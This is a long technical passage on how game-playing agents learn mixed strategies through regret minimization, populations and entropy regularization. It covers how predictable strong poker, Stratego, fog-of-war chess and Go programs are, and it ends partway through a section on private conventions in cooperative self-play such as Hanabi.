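Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, applies regret matching separately at every information set of a larger game. It needs a payoff for each action there, even if the player's own strategy rarely leads to that point. For an information set I, CFR uses the counterfactual value

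v(I, a) = Σ_{h∈I} P₋ᵢ(h) uᵢ(h, a).

Here P₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent would bring about situation h if player i tried to reach it, and uᵢ(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking action a there. The regret update is then

R_T(I, a) = Σₜ [vₜ(I, a) − Σ_b σₜ(I, b) vₜ(I, b)].

In Kuhn poker, a bluff can emerge from these sums. Suppose player 2 holds the jack after a check, and player 1 always folds the queen and always calls with the king. Betting the jack wins 1 chip against the queen and loses 2 against the king, an average of −1/2, while checking always loses 1. Player 2's regret for not betting builds up, so player 2 begins to bluff. This raises player 1's regret for folding the queen. Once player 1 calls with the queen a third of the time, betting and checking the jack both average −1, so player 2 gains nothing by changing how often it bluffs.

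As in fictitious play, the guarantee covers the average strategy. CFR gives more weight in this average to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach the information set. Rudolph and colleagues call CFR the gold standard for games small enough to store in a table, but say it has been hard to extend to neural networks, partly because some versions learn from very noisy estimates.

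### Populations of predictable agents

Another approach keeps the policies that training produces and works out how to mix them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts with a small set of policies and builds a table of how each does against the others. It finds an equilibrium of this table, uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against the resulting mixture, and adds the new policy to the set.

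In rock-paper-scissors, a population containing only "always rock" gains "always paper". The equilibrium between these two is to use paper every time, so the next addition is "always scissors". With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to pick each a third of the time. An opponent that doesn't see which member was picked faces 1.58 bits of uncertainty, although each member is completely predictable. In a longer game, the opponent can use the early moves to work out which member it is facing.

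AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a more elaborate population called a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a league of main agents, main exploiters that looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters that looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. This gives a main agent plenty of practice against opponents that exploit its habits. However, a developer who deploys only one main agent gets that agent's own randomness without the variety of the league.

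Training a population also takes a lot of compute, because finding each new best response is a reinforcement learning problem in itself. Recent work has therefore looked for ways to make the latest policy play a mixed strategy on its own.

### Adding randomness to the objective

The usual method is regularization, a term in the objective that keeps the policy close to random play or to a reference policy. With an entropy bonus, the agent maximizes

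expected reward + τ · H(π),

where the weight τ, often called the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. A more general version subtracts τ · KL(π‖ρ), where ρ is the reference policy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a))

measures how far π has moved from ρ. If ρ plays every action with equal probability, this differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant.

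In matching pennies, an entropy bonus pulls both players toward 1/2. Close to equilibrium, with entropy measured in natural logarithms, each gradient step now multiplies x² + y² by

(1 − 4ητ)² + 16η².

The spiral turns inward only if this factor is below 1, which requires η < τ / (2(1 + τ²)). With a step size of 0.05 and no bonus, the squared distance grows by 4% per step. With τ = 0.2, it shrinks by about 4%. If τ then drops to 0.05 at the same step size, the distance grows again. A designer who weakens the regularization therefore has to take smaller steps as well.

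The entropy bonus also changes the solution, which is a good reason to weaken it. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 2/3. If each player also receives an entropy bonus, they settle on different probabilities.

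| Weight τ | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | Player 1's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.638 | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.686 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.002 |
| Limit as τ approaches 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

With a large bonus, player 1 plays too randomly, and player 2 can exploit this. The bonus has to be strong enough early in training to stop the cycling, and weak enough by the end for player 1 to choose its actions with the right probabilities.

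Two algorithms have been especially influential. Regularized Nash dynamics, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, changes the reward itself:

r̃ᵢ = rᵢ − τ log(πᵢ(aᵢ)/ρᵢ(aᵢ)) + τ log(π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)/ρ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)).

A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy would, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. Magnetic mirror descent leaves the reward alone and regularizes each update:

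π_{t+1} = argmax_π { E_{a∼π}[q(a)] − τ KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ) }.

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and ρ is called the magnet. The last term limits the size of the step from the current policy πₜ.

*NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed, uniform magnet does not reach a Nash equilibrium, as in the upper rows of the table. Designers can get closer by lowering τ or by letting the magnet follow the policy. Kubicek and colleagues report that either change eventually leads regularized methods to an equilibrium, but *NashDreamer* reports no known proof of this for magnetic mirror descent in particular. Much of the support for using these changes in large games is therefore experimental.

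Early experiments seemed to favour the specialized algorithms. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced magnetic mirror descent, which became less exploitable as it trained, while PPO with default settings did not. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the settings explained the difference, partly because magnetic mirror descent had used more entropy regularization than is usual for single agents. In 7,000 training runs on five games where they could calculate exploitability exactly, methods based on fictitious play, PSRO-style populations and CFR did not outperform well-tuned policy gradient methods, including PPO.

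### How Ataraxos lowers its entropy

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, the largest demonstration of this approach. Ataraxos has beaten the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the type of an opposing piece only in battle.

Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. The arranging network receives an entropy bonus. The moving network's reference policy picks a random movable piece, then a random legal move for that piece. The weight on the moving network's reference-policy term is 0.05 divided by the iteration number to the power 0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over a run of about 42,000 iterations. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, falls twentyfold over the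 same run.

The entropy of both networks declined smoothly during training. When Sokota and colleagues lowered the regularization too slowly, the agent remained underdeveloped. When they lowered it too fast, the agent improved rapidly at first, but then its entropy collapsed, it could learn little more, and it was often easy to exploit. They describe the collapse only qualitatively, but in a separate comparison with three runs per setting, annealing (gradually lowering) the regularization made a material difference to playing strength.

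Sokota and colleagues also applied the method to Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego, and to the card games dou dizhu and Hanabi. In dou dizhu, one player competes against a team of two. In Hanabi, all players share one score, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. This is close to a comparison of one method under different objectives.

| Game | Objective | Initial weight on regularization | How the weight changes |
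|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego, arranging pieces | Zero-sum | 0.1 | Falls to about 0.004 |
| Stratego, moving pieces | Zero-sum | 0.05 | Falls to about 0.002 |
| Barrage, moving pieces | Zero-sum | 0.04 | Falls to 0.006 within about 560 iterations, then stays there |
| Dou dizhu | One player against a team of two | 0.1 | Constant for 500 iterations, then falls with the square root of the iteration number |
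| Hanabi | Common payoff | 0.037 | Falls to 0.030 |

The entropy weight, which encourages an agent to randomize, falls by only a fifth in Hanabi, compared with 96% in Stratego. This is surprising because a cooperative team that remembers what it has seen doesn't need to randomize. The designers evidently chose these values because they worked in training, and entropy has uses in cooperative training that are unrelated to opponents.

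The entropy-bonus weights are not enough to tell how random the finished agents are, because the games differ in their rewards and numbers of actions. Sokota and colleagues published entropy curves only for Stratego. With a bonus of weight τ, a policy choosing between two actions whose values differ by Δ should pick the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^{Δ/τ}). At τ = 0.03, this is 42% if the difference is 0.01 and about 3% if it is 0.1. A Hanabi agent can therefore keep a large bonus throughout training and still be nearly deterministic whenever one action is clearly better.

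Deployment can change an agent's randomness again. Before each move in Stratego, Ataraxos simulates possible continuations, uses the results to adjust its policy, and samples a move from the adjusted policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the pull toward the random reference policy from this adjustment, Ataraxos's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, went from 2218 to 2174, with overlapping margins of error. Removing the pull toward the trained policy cut the rating to 1733. Most of the useful randomness was apparently already in the trained policy.

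### Training with and without the bonus

Ataraxos always had some regularization, so its results cannot show what happens without any. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compares training with and without an entropy bonus in a four-player card game whose players race to empty their hands. Without the bonus, the policy's entropy fell steadily during PPO training, and the agent often gave one action a probability above 90%, even in ambiguous situations such as the opening play. Patwa then trained agents with two sizes of bonus and tested each against three fixed programs, where a player of equal strength would win 25% of games.

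| Weight on entropy | Wins against random play | Wins against a greedy program | Wins against a stronger rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

The moderate bonus probably helped by improving exploration during training. Patwa suggests that it helped partly by keeping the agent from becoming predictable, but the test opponents follow fixed rules and don't try to anticipate the agent, so unpredictability could not have helped against them. Patwa also did only one training run per setting and did not measure exploitability.

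Straka and colleagues used a similar method for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which two players move simultaneously and see only the area around their own territory. Their agent trained with PPO against its current self and was rewarded only for winning or losing. An entropy bonus, meant to keep the policy from settling too early on narrow strategies, fell from 0.05 to about 0.006. The agent reached superhuman play, finishing first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month deployment and beating the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

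This shows that a league is not necessary for superhuman play in such a game. Straka and colleagues report no run without the entropy bonus, so we can't tell whether it is necessary. They tried three combinations of schedules for the bonus and the learning rate, with one run each, and all three reached similar strength. They suspect that the range a schedule covers matters more than its exact shape.

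Averaging also helped here. The deployed agent used a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand iterations. From iteration 4,000 onward, the averaged version beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by 65 Elo points on average. Fictitious play averages strategies rather than parameters, but Straka and colleagues think parameter averaging may help for a related reason, by retaining behaviour suited to opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

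### The objective or the added term

All these large systems combine a competitive objective with a term that favours randomness, so it is hard to tell how much of their randomness comes from competition.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the randomness of self-play policies to the game. They argue that when an agent learns alone, randomness is largely a way of exploring and fades with training, but in self-play it persists because equilibrium policies are generally random. Their example is matching pennies, where the second player needs to randomize only because the first player's coin is hidden. The modified game with the double prize for tails supports their view. An entropy bonus pulls both players toward 1/2, but as the bonus weakens they approach 2/3, which depends only on the payoffs. Fictitious play and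 regret matching find the equilibrium odds without a bonus.

The same payoffs can also produce a nearly deterministic agent if the regularization is wrong. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player must cross a grid to the square for its chosen action, and forfeits if it runs out of time. A strong entropy bonus kept the agents wandering and forfeiting. By the time the bonus was weak enough for them to reach the squares, it was too weak to make them mix, and they settled near a pure strategy. The researchers then replaced the bonus with a constant pull toward a moving average of the agent's own past parameters. Agents trained this way stopped forfeiting and kept circling close to the mixed equilibrium. The averaged policy had no built-in preference for uniform play, so the agents needed something to stabilize their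 learning, but not necessarily a reward for randomness.

The evidence suggests that, where a predictable player would lose, the payoffs determine how often a player should choose each action. Regularization, or some form of averaging, seems to determine whether training finds those probabilities and stays near them. Regularization can also create randomness that the payoffs do not require. In Kuhn poker, for example, an entropy bonus favours the more random of player 1's optimal strategies. Two developers could therefore train equally strong agents for the same game, one much easier to predict than the other, because they chose different regularization.

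## How predictable strong competitive agents turn out to be

The poker and Stratego programs that beat the best human players randomize their actions, and people who have faced them describe them as hard to read. The amount of randomness varies widely. One poker program won a competition with almost no randomness, and the leading program for fog-of-war chess chooses among at most three moves. Go programs, which need no randomness, had fixed weaknesses that an opponent could learn.

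### Poker programs that plan for every hand

A poker program can't choose well by looking only at its own cards, because opponents draw conclusions from how it would have played other cards. Suppose that on the last round of betting the pot holds P chips and a player bets B, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff that will lose to any call. If a fraction f of these bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins P + B with probability f and otherwise loses B. Calling is worth exactly as much as folding when

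f(P + B) = (1 − f)B, so f = B / (P + 2B).

A player who bets the size of the pot should therefore be bluffing a third of the time. In Kuhn poker, where the pot holds 2 chips and the bet is 1, the formula gives 1/4, which is the share of jacks among the hands that player 2 bets. An opponent gains nothing by knowing this fraction. The opponent should always call a player who bluffs more often than this and always fold to one who bluffs less often.

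In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had come extremely close to a perfect strategy for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. They used a faster version of counterfactual regret minimization, which ran for 68.5 days. An opponent using the best possible counter-strategy would win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average. Someone who played that counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years could still not confidently tell Cepheus from a perfect player by the results.

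The developers put Cepheus on a website where visitors could play against it and inspect its strategy. Over two years it played about 3.6 million hands and won an average of 0.17 big blinds per hand. Even the top fifth of regular players lost 0.087 big blinds per hand. Publishing the strategy did not visibly hurt its results, as the minimax theorem would suggest.

Some of Cepheus's choices are nearly certain to anyone who has read its published strategy. The dealer acts first and may fold, call or raise, but as dealer Cepheus calls only 0.06% of the time, and no more than 0.5% of the time with any particular hand. Even without seeing its cards, a reader of the strategy has less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether it will open with a call. As dealer, Cepheus also almost never makes the last raise allowed in the first round. With a pair of aces, the best starting hand, it does so less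 than 0.01% of the time.

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, is far too large to solve this way. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that the two-player version has 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Their program Libratus first solved a simplified game that left out most bet sizes and grouped similar hands. During play, it followed this solution in the early rounds, then computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. Its calculations covered every pair of cards it might hold because, as Brown and Sandholm explain, the value of an action such as a bluff depends on how often the player takes it.

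In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker against four professionals over 20 days. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The professionals studied its play together and found weaknesses. But according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, a program analysed these each evening and repaired the three most important overnight. The match therefore can't show whether the professionals would eventually have beaten a fixed strategy.

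Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em against professionals in 2019, using a fixed strategy that they could study. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes how it chooses an action after the first round of betting. It calculates the probability that it would have reached the current situation with each possible hand, works out a strategy for all those hands together, and only then looks up what to do with the hand it holds.

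In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five professionals from a pool of 13. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track their habits. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

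Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days as a sign that the professionals could not find a weakness to exploit. This is reasonable, but the standard error is so large that a modest improvement by the professionals would have been hard to see. The minimax theorem also doesn't guarantee that Pluribus is safe from exploitation, because it does not cover games with more than two players.

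The professionals' comments fit the design. Darren Elias said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that Pluribus's "major strength is its ability to use mixed strategies." He added that human players try to do the same, but most can't randomize perfectly and consistently. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, quotes Chris Ferguson: "It's really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand."

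Pluribus also had habits that anyone could learn. After ending one betting round with a call, it opened the next with a bet far more often than professionals do. During training it stopped opening by just calling the big blind, except from the small blind, the seat that has already put in half that amount. Ferguson's remark was about guessing its cards, which is a different problem from knowing its habits.

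### A champion that hardly randomized

In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, a program that almost never randomized finished first. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) describes two ways to remove randomness from a strategy. Purification keeps only the most probable action at each information set and randomizes only to break ties. Thresholding removes actions with probabilities below a cutoff and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

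The Carnegie Mellon team entered two versions of the same program in two-player no-limit hold'em. The purified version won the division that ranked programs by total winnings. The other version, which dropped actions with a probability below 15%, came third in a division that eliminated the weakest program in each round. The purified version also beat the other version directly, by 0.08 big blinds per hand, and did better than it against all but one of the remaining programs.

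One reason is that the discarded randomness came partly from simplifying the game. Ganzfried and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. In their example, player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left, middle or right. With the example's one free number set to 1, player 1's winnings are as follows.

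| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the simplified game leaves out "right". Player 1 should then play up a third of the time and down two-thirds. In the full game, player 2 always plays right, so this mix loses an average of 2. Purification turns the mix into "always down", which loses only 1 and is the correct strategy for the full game.

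To test how common this is, Ganzfried and colleagues generated 1.5 million zero-sum games with four actions per player and random payoffs. They solved a simplified version of each game, with each player's fourth action removed, and played player 1's strategy from that solution against an equilibrium opponent in the full game. Purifying the strategy improved the result in 17.44% of games, worsened it in 11.48% and made no difference in 71.08%. On average, player 1 lost 0.051 with purification and 0.055 without it.

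The high share of unchanged results partly reflects the test, because player 1 loses nothing by always choosing the same action from the equilibrium mix when its equilibrium opponent doesn't react. A test against such an opponent can show how much an agent loses by being unnecessarily random, but not how much it could lose by being predictable.

The competition had the same limitation because, of the 17 programs whose entrants described how they worked, 15 played fixed strategies and only 2 tried to exploit their opponents. Ganzfried and colleagues therefore also measured how much a best-responding opponent could win from two limit hold'em programs, their own GS6 and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean.

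| Actions kept | Exploitability of GS6 | Exploitability of Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 463.6 | 235.2 |
| Probability of at least 0.05 | 326.1 | 243.7 |
| Probability of at least 0.15 | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| Probability of at least 0.25 | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| Only the most probable | 349.9 | 437.2 |

The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Removing randomness made GS6 harder to exploit, though removing only some of it worked best. Hyperborean became easier to exploit with every step, and full purification nearly doubled its exploitability. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that more of Hyperborean's randomness was useful because the program came from a more detailed version of poker. An observer can't tell from the amount of randomness alone whether it protects a program or is left over from a poor approximation.

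### Chess with and without fog

Ordinary chess has an optimal strategy that uses no randomness because both players see the whole board. In fog-of-war chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the opponent's king. The number of positions consistent with what a player has seen can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink back within a few moves.

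*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for fog of war chess. Zhang and Sandholm explain that a strong player has to randomize at least some of the time. The pieces and most of the rules are those of chess, so the need for randomness comes from the fog, which hides part of the board from each player.

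Before each move, Obscuro draws a random sample of a few hundred positions that fit its observations. It builds a tree of possible continuations and calculates an approximate equilibrium for that tree, which gives each move a probability. It then keeps at most the three most probable moves, and keeps more than one only if it calculates that its strategy guarantees at least as good a result as it had expected before the turn. Someone who could see the finished calculation would therefore face at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about the move. A second run from the same position could produce a different shortlist, because it would draw a different sample.

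This limit on randomness made Obscuro much stronger. It scored 70.2% in 1,000 games against a version that could randomize more freely, counting draws as half a win. As in the poker competition, the opponent was not looking for patterns, so the result mainly shows that many of the less probable moves were bad.

People had more opportunity to look for patterns in Obscuro's games. The program won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4. That match took two days, and the player could study the first ten games overnight. Twenty games are not many for learning a strategy that covers so many positions, but the player might well have noticed a simple, repeated mistake.

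Zhang and Sandholm also note that even a perfect player of this game would sometimes lose to an opponent who moved at random. Obscuro very occasionally leaves its king open to an early queen attack, though it won all 1,000 of its test games against random play.

### Stratego and an opponent who could adapt

Stratego has more hidden information than poker, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash, the leading program before Ataraxos, won 42 of the 50 counted games on a Stratego website in April 2022. Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, note that DeepNash's opponents were well below the top level. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of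 the highest-ranked players it met.

In a harder test of Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues had Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, play 20 games against it over three weeks, with time to prepare between games. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

The result is more impressive because strong play in Stratego requires so much randomization that competent players beat top players more often than in chess. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought Ataraxos had a large handicap because Niemeijer could adapt and Ataraxos could not.

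Niemeijer had more time to learn in Barrage, the smaller version of the game. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that did not simulate continuations before moving, and lost 26–21 with 3 draws. He then played 50 games against the full version, which set up its pieces the same way and played in a similar style, and lost 31–14 with 5 draws. His experience evidently did not outweigh the benefit of the simulations. We can't tell whether the experience helped him at all, since he did not play the weaker version again.

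Players said that Ataraxos arranged its pieces less predictably than people do and that its movements made the pieces harder to identify. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but used others that people consider too risky. The developers collected these impressions, and impressions of predictability can be wrong, as Schuff and colleagues found with their review-labelling program. In a stronger test, players would guess the types of the hidden pieces, and researchers would count how often they were right against Ataraxos and against human opponents.

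The same players also described clear tendencies. Ataraxos puts valuable pieces near the front and its flag in a back corner more often than people do, and it keeps its scouts, which can cross the board in one move, until later in the game. Its developers published the probability of finding each type of piece on each square. Ataraxos surrounds its flag with bombs in about two-thirds of games, and a random draw decides whether to mirror the whole arrangement from left to right. Someone who has studied these figures still has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about whether bombs surround the flag and one bit about which side the flag is on.

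### Fixed weaknesses in Go

Niemeijer could learn about Ataraxos only by playing it. But researchers studying Go programs could train an opponent automatically and let it query the program's network on any position. They found weaknesses that years of play against people had not made obvious.

Go has perfect information, so a program could in principle play deterministically without putting itself at a disadvantage. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. The adversaries were not good at Go but won by causing KataGo to make serious mistakes. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without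 a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, which adds positions from known attacks to the training games. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence, it won 92% of its games. A later version of KataGo, from May 2024, lost 56% of its games against another adversary, even when it searched about a thousand times as much as superhuman play requires.

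The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games against it. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and adversaries beat that program too.

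None of the three defences had solved the problem by 2024. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had also learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II after first losing to them. They suggested this might be because the training methods don't guarantee an equilibrium.

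Competitive training left the Go program KataGo with an error that an informed opponent could trigger repeatedly. The weakness did not come from playing deterministically, as it would in matching pennies. Before the attacks, even people who knew the program well had little reason to expect the error.

### Putting a mixed strategy into words

A table of probabilities describes a mixed strategy completely, but a person can do little with one that has trillions of entries. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such tables into short rules. They collected more than 250 million decisions in no-limit hold'em from a commercial solver, a program that calculates approximate equilibrium strategies.

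The first step was to train a decision tree to imitate the solver. At each branching point, the tree uses at most five quantities, such as the strength of the hand compared with the others the player might hold, to divide the probability among the branches. Each route through the tree ends in a single action, so the probability of betting is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that end in a bet. This keeps the strategy mixed while making each step simple enough to read.

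Wang and colleagues produce a rule for a hand by comparing it with hands that the solver plays differently in the same situation. In one example, the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and a player holding a ten and a nine must respond to a raise. The player needs a seven to complete a straight. The solver never folds this hand and mixes calling with raising, but a language model that received no rule mostly folded. The rule compared the hand with a jack and a four, which also needs a seven but which the solver folds, and described differences in the strength of the draw and in expected value. With this rule, one model, GPT-5.5, moved close to the solver's mix.

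Wang and colleagues ran the full test on eight language model configurations. The models had to predict the solver's probabilities for hands whose answers they had not been given. The error in the table is the average difference between the predicted and actual probability of each action, so 0.211 means the predictions were off by about 21 percentage points per action.

| What the language models received | Average error |
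|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus raw numbers from the solver | 0.256 |
| The same situation and hand, plus the hand's route through the tree | 0.173 |
| The same situation and hand, plus a rule that contrasts it with other hands | 0.100 |

With the rules, the models also identified the solver's most probable action in 76.1% of cases, up from 57.2%. The raw numbers made the predictions worse, so access to a program's calculations does not by itself make the program easier to predict. In a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the same kind of rules reduced the error from 0.174 to 0.105.

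The simplified tree also played reasonably well. In two complete poker endgames, its exploitability was about 0.35% of the pot, versus about 0.14% for a tree that could use more quantities at each branch. Wang and colleagues trained the trees on these same endgames, so the figures measure how much playing strength a short description loses, not how well the trees would play in new situations.

The rules would not let someone at a poker table anticipate an opponent in the same way, because a player facing a bet doesn't know the opponent's hand. The procedure for choosing a rule uses what the solver knows about that hand, including its strategy for it, although the language model never sees that strategy. One author, Philippe Beardsell, works for GTO Wizard, a poker-solver company with an interest in showing that people can learn from solvers. The experiment does show that random play can be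 explained, because the rules improved predictions of how often the solver takes each action.

### Unpredictable actions and unpredictable distributions

An observer may be surprised by an agent because the agent's actions vary, or because the observer has the wrong idea of how they vary. If the actions follow the distribution p while the observer expects q, the observer's average surprise in bits is

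−Σ p(a) log₂ q(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

As the observer learns the distribution, the divergence KL(p‖q), here with logarithms to base 2, shrinks to zero and only the entropy H(p) remains.

Ataraxos surrounds its flag with bombs in two-thirds of games. A player who knows this has an average surprise of 0.918 bits. A player who instead expects bombs around the flag in 95% of games has an average surprise of 1.49 bits, of which 0.57 come from the mistaken expectation. Experience can remove the 0.57 bits but not the other 0.918.

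Learning even this one probability by observation takes many games. After 20 games, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 21 percentage points, too wide to tell two-thirds from a half. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 340 games. Niemeijer faced a stable distribution throughout his 20-game match, but he could not have measured most of it. For the professionals who played Libratus, the overnight repairs could also change the distribution they had studied the day before.

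Access to the program can replace much of this observation. Anyone could look up Cepheus's probabilities, and Ataraxos's developers published the probabilities for its arrangements. Libratus, Pluribus and Obscuro calculate much of their strategy during play, so no complete table exists to publish, and an observer would have to run the program in each situation of interest. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code for Pluribus because people play poker for money.

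Access to an agent is not enough to predict its failures if nobody knows which situations to test. KataGo's code and networks were public and its policy did not change between games, but researchers had to train an adversary against it to show how reliably it could lose.

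## Why cooperative self-play produces private conventions

As in the restaurant game, agents that learn together can become highly predictable to each other while remaining unpredictable to outsiders. The convention they settle on can depend on chance events early in training.

### How an accident becomes a code

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a guessing game to show how private conventions arise. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and sends Bob the signal "on" or "off". Bob sees only the signal and guesses the pet. Both receive 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

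Suppose Alice signals "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog with probability 1/2 + x, and Bob reads the signals that way with probability 1/2 + y. Counted in units of 10 points, each player's expected payoff is 4xy, so a gradient step of size η gives

x′ = x + 4ηy and y′ = y + 4ηx.

In matching pennies the second equation had a minus sign, which sent the players in circles. With a plus sign, adding and subtracting the equations gives

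x′ + y′ = (1 + 4η)(x + y) and x′ − y′ = (1 − 4η)(x − y).

The players become more alike, and any leaning they share grows. Suppose Alice happens to start by signalling "on" for 51% of cats and "off" for 51% of dogs, while Bob guesses at random. "On" now indicates a cat slightly more than half the time, so Bob earns slightly more by answering "cat" and begins to do so more often. This gives Alice a reason to send "on" for cats more often. With η = 0.05, both follow this code about 98% of the time after 25 steps. If Alice had started at 49%, they would have learned the opposite code just as quickly.

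Training penalizes neither code. In self-play, one network often plays both parts, so both players have the same training history. A pair trained together scores 10 with its own code, but an Alice from one run scores −10 with a Bob from a run that learned the opposite code. The full game also lets Alice give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, which would score 7 with any partner who believes what he sees. Self-play gives her no reason to do this, because a private code scores 10.

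### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a single choice. Two players who can't communicate each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Self-play agents learn to agree on one of the nine interchangeable levers and earn 1 per round. If training is equally likely to settle on any of them, agents from two separate runs match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the odd lever, but Hu and colleagues point out that an algorithm that maximizes a team's score with itself would never choose it. In their experiment, with 30 training runs per method, the self-play agents reached the full score in training but failed to coordinate with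 agents from other runs.

The levers in this game were deliberately given no names, colours or positions that could help the players choose the same one. By contrast, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that two people who lose each other in New York might both think of the same landmark because they know the same city. Many real tasks offer such cues, but the self-play objective doesn't reward an agent for using them.

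### Hints in Hanabi

Researchers have studied this problem most in Hanabi, a card game for two to five players. The team tries to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see every hand but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card out of order. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but under the official rules it scores zero if it loses all its lives.

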